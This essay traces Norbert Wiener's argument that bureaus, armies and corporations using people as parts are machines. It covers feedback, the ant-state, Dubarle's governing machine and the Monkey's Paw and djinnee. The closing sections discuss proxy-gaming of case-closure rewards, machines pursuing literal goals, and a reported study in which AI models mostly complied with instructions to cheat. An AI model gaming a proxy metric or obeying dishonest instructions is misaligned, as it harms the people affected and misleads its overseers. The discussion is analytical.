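# Norbert Wiener on Bureaucracies and Corporations as "Machines of Flesh and Blood"

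## Wiener and large organizations before 1950

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argued that an organization that uses people as parts, rather than as responsible persons, is itself a machine and as dangerous as one made of metal. He called bureaus, armies and corporations of this kind "machines of flesh and blood." Decades later, other writers made the related argument that the corporation is a working example of misaligned artificial intelligence, a system that effectively pursues a goal different from the one its makers or the public want.

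Wiener's father Leo, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, taught him at home and pushed him hard. Norbert had a degree from Tufts at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, as the physicist Freeman Dyson recounts in The New York Review of Books, and he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until he died. He made his name in pure mathematics, but he liked engineers and physiologists and learned to talk to them in their own terms. His contact with physiology went back to his youth, when Leo took him to visit the laboratory of a friend, Walter B. Cannon, who studied homeostasis, the ability of a living body to hold its internal state steady. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) counts Cannon's concept among the foundations of cybernetics, and Wiener later judged whole societies by it.

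### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow began working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. In an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison explains that a shell could take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to fire at where the plane would be.

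Extending the plane's course in a straight line fails to predict its position once the pilot starts to dodge. But the pilot's ability to dodge is limited, as Wiener explained in *Cybernetics* (1948). Too sharp a turn makes the pilot faint and may break up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Past motion therefore helps predict future motion. Wiener and Bigelow looked for the rule of prediction that minimizes the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. They could calculate this average for any rule from the statistics of such flight paths, then use the calculus of variations to find the best one.

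According to Galison, the predictor never worked well more than a couple of seconds ahead, and the Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories that it could have sooner. The project's lasting result was the way Wiener had learned to treat the people involved. The fire-control system usually included a human gun-pointer, and Wiener wrote that the designer had to know his delays and habits "in order to incorporate them mathematically into the machines they control." Wiener treated the pilot the same way. If the plane rocked from side to side, the calculation was the same whether the cause was the pilot, the design or the wind. Galison writes that Wiener came to see both pilot and gunner as servomechanisms, or self-correcting devices, within a single system.

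Wiener, who later complained that organizations use people as parts, had himself written equations with people as parts. This is awkward but hardly a contradiction, since the equations describe how a gunner and his gun behave together and don't address whether anyone ought to spend his life as the gunner.

### Feedback, information and entropy

Wiener and Bigelow concluded that the important factor in purposive action, human or mechanical, was feedback: using information about what an action actually did to correct the next one. With a household thermostat, for example, someone sets the desired temperature, and a thermometer measures the room's actual temperature. If the room is too cold, the thermostat increases the flow of fuel, then cuts it once the room has warmed. The thermostat responds only to the temperature, so it makes the same correction whether the room was cooled by an open window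 or a hard frost.

Feedback can also go wrong, as when a badly designed thermostat keeps overcorrecting and the house swings between too hot and too cold. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, a former colleague of Cannon's, whether any patients behave like this. He immediately answered that people with injuries to the cerebellum may reach for a cigarette, swing past it, swing back too far, and never get hold of it. The three took this as strong confirmation that the nervous system works by feedback and published a joint paper in 1943. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* credits Wiener and Rosenblueth with bringing Cannon's homeostasis into control engineering. In 1947 they named the new field cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, which is also the root, through Latin, of "governor".

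For Wiener, information measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities. Less probable messages carry more information. "Cliches, for example, are less illuminating than great poems," he wrote. The unit of information is a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, so a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* units. The result of a coin toss carries one unit, a message that had one chance in eight carries three, and a message that was certain in advance carries none.

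Entropy, the opposite quantity, measures disorder and tends to grow in a closed system. Living things and some machines hold it back temporarily and locally by taking in energy and information from outside and acting on that information. Wiener admitted in a footnote that some readers doubted whether the physicist's entropy and biological disorganization are precisely the same thing, and he put off answering them. His social argument requires only the weaker claim that order decays unless something keeps correcting it.

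### From the thermostat to the army

Wiener's case for applying these ideas to an army or a firm begins with how orders work. Controlling another person's actions means sending that person a message, and the control works only if the sender also watches for signs that the message was understood and obeyed. Like all messages, orders usually degrade in transit and never improve. It makes little difference to the sender whether they pass through wires or people.

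His best illustration is a railway signal tower. The signalman pulls levers that set distant switches and signals. He must not assume that they have moved, because a switch may have frozen in place or snow may have bent a signal arm, so each one has a telltale in the tower that shows its real position. Wiener called this the mechanical equivalent of a naval custom in which every subordinate repeats an order back to his superior to show that he has heard and understood it. The tower and the ship use the same feedback loop, though the ship's runs through sailors. A firm lacks this loop if its head office sends out instructions but never learns what the branches did.

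The step from machines to institutions was thus short, and others wanted Wiener to take it quickly. From 1946 the Josiah Macy Foundation brought mathematicians, engineers and physiologists together with social scientists in New York to discuss feedback. Two of the anthropologists there, Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, urged Wiener to give a large part of his energy to the social side of cybernetics. He agreed that a society, like an individual, is an organization bound together by communication and containing feedback loops, but he declined. He said that good statistics need long runs under constant conditions and that societies change too much to provide them, so there is little use in pooling figures on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process. Wiener had a vocabulary for organizations and some firm opinions about them, but not a science of them, and he doubted that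 the mathematics would ever carry over with much precision.

### The last chapter of *Cybernetics*

The opinions fill the final chapter of the 1948 edition, "Information, Language, and Society". Wiener started with the puzzle of how a beehive can act flexibly as one when all its nervous tissue belongs to individual bees with no permanent connection to each other. He reasoned that only communication could join them, and concluded that a community extends just as far as information effectively passes within it. He also proposed a rough measure of a group's independence, which compares the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number it makes inside.

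On this account, a fact that one person knows becomes the group's knowledge only when it changes that person's behavior in a way that others notice and act on. Well-informed individuals may therefore know very little as a group. Wiener wrote that the state, like the wolf pack, though he hoped to a lesser extent, is "stupider than most of its components." He aimed the remark at business executives and heads of great laboratories, who liked to assume that a community must be more intelligent than a person because it is larger.

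Wiener then asked how well societies regulate themselves, and found them surprisingly bad at it. He rejected the standard American view that the free market regulates society because competition among selfish traders settles prices and serves the common good. He based his argument on the theory of games, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. With two players, the theory often gives a definite best way to play. With many, the players do better by forming coalitions, but which coalitions they form is not determined, and they usually end up betraying one another. If they tire of this and agree to live in peace, whoever breaks the agreement first gains the most. "There is no homeostasis whatever," Wiener wrote, and pointed to booms and failures, dictatorships and revolutions, and wars that everyone loses.

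This argument weakens the confident claim that competition *must* regulate itself, but it doesn't show that real markets never settle. The theory leaves the outcome of a game open, and Wiener himself called its perfectly clever, perfectly ruthless player a perversion of the facts. He thought real people were neither wholly knaves nor wholly fools, although he believed that advertisers and political parties had become good at using opinion samplings and radio ratings to steer people's foolish side.

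Wiener judged small communities much more favorably. In a country town that has run long enough to develop common standards, he saw decent care for the unfortunate, reasonable upkeep of the roads, and tolerance for people who have offended once or twice, because the neighbors will have to go on living with them. A man who habitually takes advantage of others meets public opinion everywhere, until he has to leave "in self-defense." The feedback loop is short because everyone sees the conduct and the response reaches the person responsible. Wiener relied on general observation for this, without case studies or figures. He did not claim that what is stable is good, and he granted that customs outsiders find repugnant may stabilize a village very well. The pressure that drives out a cheat could presumably also drive out a harmless eccentric.

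Wiener argued that in a large community the powerful break this loop. They use wealth to protect themselves from hunger, privacy and anonymity to protect themselves from public opinion, and libel law and ownership of the means of communication to protect themselves from criticism. He thought ownership of the means of communication was by far the most important of these protections. A society too big for its members to meet depends on newspapers, books, radio, films, schools and churches to carry its information. Each of these also has a second function, such as earning money for a proprietor, and in a society based on buying and selling the second function displaces the first. The country paper still gathers its own village gossip but buys its national news and political opinions ready-made. Book publishers seek titles that book clubs will buy in bulk. College presidents and bishops run expensive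 institutions and must seek money from those who have it.

Wiener identified three ways this narrows what a society can learn about itself. First, profitable media drive out less profitable ones. Second, the surviving media belong to a small class of wealthy men and naturally express that class's opinions. Third, because the media are a road to power, they attract the people who most want power. As a result, powerful people own the media that should correct them.

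He had no remedy. Friends who hoped that cybernetics would do for society what physics had done for engineering reminded him of mice planning to bell the cat. He thought that good statistics were scarce and that social scientists disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market, for example, was likely to upset the stock market. Wiener describes society in the chapter as a poorly regulated organism and never calls a bureau or a company a machine.

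### The letter of 1947

Wiener's distrust of large institutions had a more personal source in the war. By Dyson's account, he decided after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to have nothing more to do with government or industry. A research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft corporation later asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

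Scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. Wiener argued that this custom was no longer innocent after the atomic bombings, because spreading knowledge of a weapon now made its use practically certain, and guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. His central charge was that scientists who do such work end up giving "unlimited powers" to the people they are least inclined to trust with them. He wrote that the experience of those who built the atomic bomb had shown this. He also attacked wartime secrecy, which had kept researchers from talking freely even to others on the same project, and warned that continuing it in peacetime would lead to the total irresponsibility of the scientist. This complaint bears closely on his later argument about organizations, because people who are not allowed to learn the purpose of their colleagues'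 work can hardly take responsibility for the whole.

Wiener knew that his refusal was nearly worthless as an obstacle to missile building. The report was government property, and he told his correspondent that it was available elsewhere with enough effort. Critics raised the same point. In *Pure Science*, published in the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable but of limited utility, and thought that Wiener's opponents had lower moral standards and better logic. That seems fair as far as it goes, since one man's abstention leaves the institution as it was. But Wiener claimed less for his refusal. He was glad of the chance to raise the issue, and wanted other scientists to see the letter so that they could decide for themselves what to do if they received the same request.

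Later that year Wiener extended his concern from missiles to automation. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, he predicted that automatic machines would devalue routine mental work as the steam shovel had devalued digging, and he objected to judging them by the money they save. He took the matter to officials of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American labor unions. They were sympathetic, but agreed with him that unions trained their people for wage disputes and shop stewardship and had nobody prepared for a question this large.

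That left the inventors in a position he called "not very comfortable." They could not suppress the new techniques, because that would only leave the work to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. They could try to make the public understand, and keep their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh what cybernetics was adding to the concentration of power. Writing in 1947, Wiener had to call this "a very slight hope," because he held that power always concentrates in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He did not argue for that claim. The closest he came to giving a reason is the passage on games, where the player who breaks the peace takes the prize.

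*Cybernetics* was a technical book with many equations in places, and lay readers asked for something they could follow. Wiener wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* for them, leaving out the mathematics and emphasizing the social themes. It appeared in 1950, and a revised edition in 1954 was tidier and less blunt about politics.

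## The ant-state and fascism

In the third chapter of the 1954 edition, "Rigidity and Learning", Wiener went from discussing the control of machines to the control of people within a page. He started with the control rooms of the Panama Canal. Messages go out to the tow locomotives, sluices and gates, and signals come back from telltales like those in his railway signal tower example. Without this feedback, a lock master could wrongly assume that a locomotive had stopped and send a battleship into the gates.

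Wiener's human example was the British defeat at Saratoga in 1777. General Burgoyne was marching an army down from Canada to meet another coming up from New York. According to Wiener, orders for the meeting had been written but through carelessness never left England, and two-way communication would have prevented Burgoyne's catastrophic defeat. Presumably officials in London would have noticed in time that no acknowledgment had arrived. The actual confusion was greater, since the government had also approved General Howe's plan to take the New York army to Philadelphia. This hardly weakens Wiener's point, because officials who compared reports from both generals could have seen that their plans conflicted.

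From this Wiener concluded that anyone who runs a government, a university or a corporation must receive messages from below as well as send them down. Otherwise they may base their policy on "a complete misconception of the facts that their underlings possess." He added that even a lecturer struggles in front of a dead-pan audience, and that applause in a theater gives the performer some of the same two-way communication.

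Later in the chapter Wiener distinguished between two levels of feedback. At the simpler level, a commander finds out whether the advance guard reached the appointed place on time. At the higher level, he finds out whether the whole strategy is working and can change it. Wiener reserved the word "learning" for this higher level. A company might track every delivery to the minute and still give its drivers no way to report that nobody wants the product.

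Wiener thought most Americans preferred a fairly loose society without great barriers to communication between individuals or classes. He didn't think the United States had achieved one, and wrote that it would fall short as long as a large part of the country believed in white supremacy. Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* treats this remark as part of a consistent opposition to racism. Even this imperfect democracy, Wiener wrote, was too anarchic for "worshipers of efficiency", who would like each man to move in an orbit laid out for him in childhood. Since Americans were ashamed to admit such a wish, he looked for it in their conduct. His examples include the businessman who shields himself from his employees with yes-men, and the head of a big laboratory who gives each subordinate a single problem and begrudges him any thought about how it fits into the whole.

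Wiener is describing types, and he named no firm or laboratory. His inference about motive is also shaky, because a laboratory head may divide up the work just to meet a deadline. Whatever the motive, a chemist who isn't allowed to ask what her result is for can't report that it undermines the project.

### Why Wiener thought ants could not learn

Wiener believed that in an ant colony each worker has its proper function, soldiers may form a separate caste, and a few specialized individuals serve as king and queen. People who copied the colony would live in what he called the "fascist ant-state", which ideally conditions everyone from birth for one occupation, so that rulers and peasants alike keep their positions for life. He argued that its admirers had misunderstood both ants and people, and he began with the ant's anatomy.

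An insect's outer skeleton, made of chitin, cannot grow, so the insect has to shed it and form a larger one. Ants also become adults through metamorphosis, which tears down and rebuilds much of the body, including parts of the nervous system. Wiener reasoned that memory needs some continuity in the structure that stores it. He knew of some evidence that memories last from larva to adult, but he doubted that anything precise could survive such radical rebuilding.

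Wiener next argued that the way insects breathe keeps them small. Air reaches an insect's tissues through fine branching tubes, and Wiener believed that it moves through them by diffusion alone. Diffusing molecules wander at random, so the time they take to travel grows with the square of the distance. If the tube is twice as long, the air takes four times as long to arrive. Wiener compared a cottage, which gets enough air through the gaps around its windows, with a skyscraper, whose inner rooms turn foul within minutes if the ventilation stops. Insect neurons are not much smaller than ours, so an insect's small body has room for far fewer of them and for little stored memory.

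Wiener also thought that an adult ant must behave almost perfectly from the beginning, with no time to practice, so its instructions must be built into its nervous system. He compared the ant to a computer with all its instructions on tape in advance and almost no feedback to help it through an uncertain future.

Wiener expected readers to ask why he dwelt on the stupidity of ants, which everyone already knew about. He answered that cybernetics treats the structure of a machine or organism as an index of its expected performance. He wanted to show that the ant's rigid behavior follows from its rigid body, so that he could make the opposite argument about people.

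A mouse lives about three years and starts breeding at three months, a twelfth of the way through its life. Humans reach puberty about a fifth of the way through theirs, and Wiener estimated that education for the "higher walks of life" lasts until about thirty, so a person may spend 40 percent of a normal life as a learner. That figure is much more accurate for a surgeon than for a farmhand, especially in 1954, although it leaves out everything people learn after thirty. Wiener concluded that a human society is as naturally based on learning as an ant society is on inherited patterns.

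Wiener thought an ant-state made of people would degrade human nature and waste most of what people can do. Someone condemned to repeat the same functions "will not even be a good ant," he wrote, since ants are built for it. He also thought it would shorten humanity's time on earth, because people with fixed functions have fewer ways to adapt when conditions change. Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, connects this to Wiener's view of communication as a game against noise, in which a player who only repeats himself is bound to lose because noise gradually wears down the message.

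### The 1950 edition

The first edition was angrier. It aimed to explain what machines could do in fields that had been purely human and to warn against exploiting them selfishly. Wiener then criticized organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. He called this an ideal of "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government" and dedicated the book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings." *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Hill, 2015) quotes his explanation that people with a "power complex" find "the mechanization of man a simple way to realize their ambitions," a line The Society Pages traces to the 1950 book.

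In the closing pages Wiener accused the United States of developing a new rigidity that borrowed its methods from the Catholic Church and the Communist Party but had the fervor of neither. He called the FBI, as a political censor, a worthy counterpart of the GPU, the Soviet secret police. He saw teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees as a new inquisition. "Ourselves without faith, we presume to punish heresy," he wrote. He had no sympathy for the ruthlessness of Communist governments, but he respected the movement's loyalties and its insistence on the rights of the worker. In a 1964 book he described his thesis as neither pro- nor anticommunist but "antirigidity", which Adamson quotes as a summary of his politics.

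The 1954 edition lacks most of this attack. Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote a book on Wiener and introduced the 1989 reprint, said he missed the "bluntness and pungency" of the original. He noted that only one brief, pointed reference to McCarthyism survived in the closing pages. The revised preface instead introduces a more philosophical theme, how modern life changed once physicists such as Willard Gibbs began to describe the world with probabilities instead of certainties.

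Heims attributed the change to the times. In 1954 the government held hearings and labeled J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, a security risk. Heims was not surprised that a publisher would then prefer to focus on something other than the misuse of technology for profit. Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India, his autobiography and several research problems, and Heims thought he paid little attention to the revision, though he must have agreed to it. Heims's explanation is an informed guess, since he cited no letters or editorial records to support it.

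Wiener gave a different reason for a milder tone. In the revised text he wrote that he had attended two large meetings with business managers since the first edition and was delighted that many of them recognized the social dangers of automation. He no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic." Both explanations could be true, but a better opinion of managers would hardly explain cutting a passage about the FBI. He also kept his references to yes-men and the ant-state.

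### What ants turned out to do

Wiener wrote about ants without having studied them closely. He had given up a doctorate in biology because he was too clumsy for the laboratory, and Hayles cites two of his colleagues who found him impatient with experimental detail. He wrongly paired the ant queen with a king, which termite colonies have but ant colonies don't. The ant queen lays eggs but doesn't give orders, so an ant colony is a poor model for a state run from the top.

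Wiener's claims about insect anatomy have held up unevenly. Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, gave caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm moth electric shocks paired with an odor. Those trained late in larval life still avoided the odor as adult moths, while those trained earlier did not. In this one species, then, memory of a simple association can survive metamorphosis, which is roughly what Wiener had conceded. He was more clearly wrong about breathing. Westneat and colleagues (2003), in *Tracheal Respiration in Insects Visualized with Synchrotron X-ray Imaging*, filmed the insides of living beetles, crickets and ants, and saw the air tubes rapidly squeeze and reopen, somewhat like lungs. Diffusion still matters in the finest tubes, but it isn't the only way air moves through an insect's body.

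The weakest step in Wiener's argument is the claim that adult ants must be nearly perfect from the start. Even if metamorphosis wiped out every larval memory, an adult could learn afterward, and adult ants do. *Teaching in Tandem-Running Ants* (Franks and Richardson, 2006) describes a small species in which an ant that knows where food is leads a nestmate to it. The leader goes on only when the follower taps it with its antennae, and would reach the food about four times faster alone. The follower learns the route, and the pair depend on the kind of two-way communication that Wiener wanted in offices.

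Workers also change jobs during their lives. For *Dynamics of Task Switching in Harvester Ants*, Gordon (1989) marked individual workers and then changed what their colonies needed. When extra food appeared, ants that had been doing other work outside the nest switched to foraging, but foragers did not switch back. Mersch, Crespi and Keller (2013) tagged the workers of six carpenter ant colonies and tracked them for 41 days. They found that workers formed groups of nurses, cleaners and foragers, and tended to move from one group to the next as they aged.

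Experience can also determine which tasks an ant does. Ravary and colleagues (2007), in *Individual Experience Alone Can Generate Lasting Division of Labor in Ants*, used genetically identical workers of the same age. They made sure that some found prey on every trip and others found none. A month later the successful ants were still foraging, while the unsuccessful ones mostly looked after the brood.

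Wiener was partly right about caste. In most species a worker cannot become a queen, and a soldier's big head is permanent. But his description of a worker with one function fixed from birth fits the ants in these studies poorly.

### Fascism as an ideal type

Wiener examined no fascist government in the chapter, and by writing "ideally" he signaled that he was describing an aspiration. His description of people bound to a function, as the serf was to the soil, sounds closer to a feudal estate or a caste system than to fascism. Fascist regimes did fix people's fates by birth, above all through race, but they also offered ambitious followers careers in the party.

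Even fascist theory left more room for initiative than the ant-state does. In *The Fascist*, Basch described a doctrine that treats people as cells of a social body, who must always be guided by the group's interest but may use their own judgment in whatever the group leaves to them. In *"Working Towards the Führer"*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1993) found something similar in Nazi practice. Hitler often gave no detailed orders, and officials competed to anticipate what he would want, which helped make policy more extreme. On this account, much of the regime's danger came from subordinates who thought for themselves about means and never questioned the ends, a danger that the ant-state comparison leaves out.

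Hayles makes a related objection to Wiener's contrast between rigid and flexible systems. She argues that he put everything he disliked, including rigidity and the reduction of people to ant-like elements, into a bad machine that he kept separate from his own projects. This is a little unfair, since Wiener had already warned in print that cybernetics would help concentrate power. But he gave her some support in this same chapter. A few pages after discussing ants, he praised as an example of learning an anti-aircraft gun that would study a target plane's movements and adjust its own rules for aiming. The gun's flexibility makes it deadlier, because learning makes a system better at its task whether or not the task is good.

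Neither the argument about people nor the case for two-way communication depends on how clever ants are. Humans have a long childhood and go on learning as adults, and an organization that forbids them to use what they learn wastes it. The argument is compatible with specialization, since a surgeon may spend decades on one operation and still be free to question how the hospital is run.

The charge of degradation is harder to defend, because Wiener based it on human anatomy. Suppose a government found a drug that made people content to repeat one task and unable to learn another. Their bodies would then suit the ant-state, and his argument from structure would no longer count against keeping them in it. He would surely have objected to the drug, but that objection depends on a moral premise about what people are owed, which he took for granted in this chapter.

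## Machines of flesh and blood: governments, armies and corporations

Wiener uses the phrase "machines of flesh and blood" at the end of the tenth chapter of the 1954 edition. The first half of the chapter mostly describes harmless devices, such as a glove that would let deaf people feel speech on their fingers. Wiener then turns to machines with "some very sinister possibilities," starting with one that plays chess.

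### From chess to war

No machine can play chess by working through every possible game. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories engineer who founded information theory, estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves and that a game of 40 moves a side could go in about 10¹²⁰ ways. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. The program scores each of its moves by the opponent's strongest reply, then chooses the move with the highest score.

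The score is a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for the real goal, checkmate. Shannon knew it could mislead. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and a program that counted the pieces then would badly misjudge the position. He therefore applied the score only after the exchanges were over.

Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that such a chess machine might play at a high amateur or even master level, and he expected later machines to learn from their past games. He warned that designers of a learning machine must decide what it cannot change through learning. He called these fixed features constraints, as opposed to preferences, which only make some behavior more likely. If the rules of chess are not among the constraints, the machine "may change without notice" into one that does something else entirely.

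Wiener worried about the next step. Shannon's paper lists machines for "strategic decisions in simplified military operations" sixth among eight possible successors, but Wiener took the idea very seriously. "Let no man think that he is talking lightly," he wrote of Shannon. Game theory had impressed Washington, and Wiener said that government agencies were bent on using it for military purposes.

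### Dubarle's governing machine

The Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle had already moved from discussing war to discussing government in general. He reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948, two months after the book came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the book's first notices in the general press and describes Dubarle as a theologian with a passion for logic. Wiener found the review so penetrating that he quoted about two pages of it.

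Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government, and calculate what would most probably happen. He granted that human affairs allow only probable forecasts, but argued that anti-aircraft predictors already dealt in probabilities and that chess machines showed a device could find a favorable move. This gave the predictors too much credit, since Wiener's own had worked poorly. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could, without using force, leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation.

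Dubarle thought this was still some way off, because people react to results and change how they play. He cited the Gallup Poll, which had just predicted the wrong winner in the American presidential election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions would make forecasts of a society stable. One was that most people were unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, perhaps with some organized means of paralyzing their awareness. The other was that people were willing to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state in which "the statistical happiness of the masses" would depend on deliberate injustice.

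Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints Dubarle's French original. Wiener's translation is close to it, but turns Dubarle's several exploiters into a single "skilled player". Dubarle's phrase "le meilleur des mondes" is also the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, an allusion lost in Wiener's translation, "the best of worlds".

Both of Dubarle's conditions change the people rather than improve the machine. A forecast can fail because people learn of it and act differently. People won't do this if they don't understand what is happening or have agreed to follow a leader. An ant-state would be easy to predict for much the same reason. Dubarle called this a "hard lesson of cold mathematics", but he gave no mathematics, and a forecast can also hold without ignorance or submission. For example, everyone in a town can know the forecast that drivers will keep to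 the right tomorrow, and it will come true because nobody gains by driving on the left. But this requires people's interests to agree more than they usually do in politics.

Dubarle soon became calmer himself. By September 1950, as Triclot recounts, he was writing that the means for a scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener took up the warning, but he thought the governing machine was far too crude to seize control by itself, since it could not show a thousandth of the independent purpose of a human being. He feared instead that one person or a group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that leaders would rule without machines, through "political techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been designed mechanically.

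Wiener thought people were safe so far because machines could not yet cope with how much people vary. A machine could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, where the differences between individuals had disappeared. His low opinion of machines' independence applied to the computers of about 1950, and he hedged it with "so far" and "yet". The fear of people being ruled by mechanical techniques doesn't depend on that opinion, because such techniques can be applied with pencil and paper.

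Wiener believed that a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, because planners in Washington and Moscow were treating their conflict as a game in which each side assumes that the other will play as well as possible. He suspected that the Russians had improved on the method by allowing for their opponents' fatigue. The machine he had in mind was a technique adapted to "a machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy," not a single device that made policy.

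Wiener gave little evidence for this large claim. He named no office or document on either side, and he said that the evidence about the Russians lay in their deeds but did not specify which ones. The passage is more useful for showing what he would count as a governing machine, which includes a committee whose members feed estimates into a fixed method and accept whatever result it produces.

### Know-what, the Monkey's Paw and the djinnee

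Wiener thought Americans were especially prone to this because they admired know-how, the skill of achieving purposes, and had little "know-what", his word for judging which purposes to pursue. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and was interested in its mechanism but not at all in the music.

Wiener drew his warnings from two old stories. One was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In Wiener's earlier telling, a father uses a magic paw to wish for £100, and an agent of his son's employer then brings him that sum as consolation for the son's death at the factory. (The sum in Jacobs's story is £200, which Wiener gave correctly in *God and Golem, Inc* in 1964.) Wiener wrote in the later book that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for." The paw stands for a decision-making machine that cannot learn and follows its instructions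 to the letter.

The djinnee comes from the *Thousand and One Nights*. A fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a spirit who at first meant to reward his rescuer but over the ages resolved to kill him. The djinnee stands for a machine that learns, which Wiener said would "in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have. The father could have avoided disaster by wording his wish better, but the fisherman had made no wish, and the danger came from how the djinnee had changed inside the jar. Careful instructions are therefore not enough for a machine that keeps changing after it receives them.

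By 1964 Wiener distinguished less sharply between machines that learn and machines that don't, and expected both to be literal-minded. He wrote that if a war game's programmers define victory in the conventional way, without making survival part of it, a learning machine will pursue victory even if doing so exterminates its own side.

### The closing passage

Wiener ended the chapter by extending the argument to organizations. When an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, he wrote, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood." A person who serves as a working part, he argued, "is in fact an element in the machine." He named bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He did not list governments, though many bureaus are government offices. Governments come into the argument through the pages on Dubarle and the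 Cold War planners.

Wiener reasons that whether something is a machine part depends on how it is used, not what it is made of, so organizations that use people as parts are machines. Anyone who leaves decisions to them runs the same risks as the father and the fisherman. A bureau may follow its instructions exactly and do terrible harm, and a corporation may adapt until it acts in ways that nobody chose. Wiener called the corporation's djinnee "a unifying figure of speech", so he was not claiming, as some later writers would, that corporations have goals of their own.

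Wiener was not consistent about which organizations he meant. He first limits his claim to organizations that use people as cogs, but two sentences later he calls bureaus and corporations machines without exception. The limited claim is much easier to defend.

Even so, something used as a part keeps its other abilities. A hammer that holds down papers really is a paperweight for the moment, but it can still drive nails. A clerk in a dull job can still notice that a decision is cruel. An organization resembles a machine more closely the more it prevents people from acting on what they notice.

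At about the same time, the French engineer Louis Couffignal was making the comparison in the other direction. According to Triclot, he planned a computer on the model of an office full of human calculators, and regarded its design as mainly a problem in the scientific organization of work. The project failed and ended in 1952. His design had no stored program and could not choose its next step based on an earlier result, so it does little to support the office as a model of intelligence.

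### An illustration: the office that closes cases

The following example uses invented figures and is not Wiener's. An office has ten hours to work and earns a reward for each case it closes. It can work carefully or hastily.

| | Careful work | Hasty work |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per case | 2 | 1 |
| Cases closed in 10 hours | 5 | 10 |
| Share decided correctly | 90% | 30% |
| Correct decisions, on average | 4.5 | 3 |
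| Wrong decisions, on average | 0.5 | 7 |

Rushing doubles the office's reward, although a third fewer people get the right decision and fourteen times as many get a wrong one. If the wrongly decided cases come back as new ones, the office can close them again and earn the reward again.

The same thing can happen whether people or software do the work. Software instructed to maximize closures would rush cases, following its instructions as literally as the paw granted the father's wish. A learning program might learn to rush on its own, and so might clerks on a bonus. Paying only for correct decisions would make careful work the better choice, but someone would have to determine which decisions were correct. When a case closes, before any appeal has arrived, it is too early to count it, just as it is too early to count the pieces halfway through an exchange of queens.

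Clerks, however, can object, tell their superiors that most of the decisions are wrong, or refuse to work that way. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested refusal with a task in which people report die rolls that nobody else sees and earn more for higher numbers. They had 390 participants write instructions for an agent who would do the reporting, then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to several AI language models. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. The human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned money by complying.

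Those models are now old, and Köbis and colleagues reduced their compliance by adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the instructions, so software can refuse too. The people in the experiment also had only a little money at stake, while a clerk who refuses may lose her job. An organization can take away its clerks' power to refuse by firing the first person who objects, or by dividing the work so finely that nobody sees a whole decision. If it succeeds, replacing the clerks with software changes very little, as Wiener's comparison implies.

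### Missing reports and wrong purposes

Wiener treated two different faults as one. Such an office might get no reports from below, which he had attacked in his chapter on two-way communication, or it might be pursuing the wrong purpose. If the director wants to help people and doesn't know that seven out of ten decisions are wrong, honest reports from the clerks would probably fix the problem. But if she knows, and keeps the bonus because next year's budget depends on the number of closures, more reports will not help, and they could make matters worse if they contain good tips for closing cases faster.

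In 1964 Wiener gave an example of why people might hold on to a bad purpose. If atomic war destroys everyone who fights it, he wrote, generals and admirals lose much of their reason for being, and missile companies lose an ideal market in which every product can be used only once. People who give the lowest estimates of the damage can therefore pass for patriots. In that atmosphere, people who program a war game will be inclined to ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive." A better flow of information would not remove their motive for forgetting.

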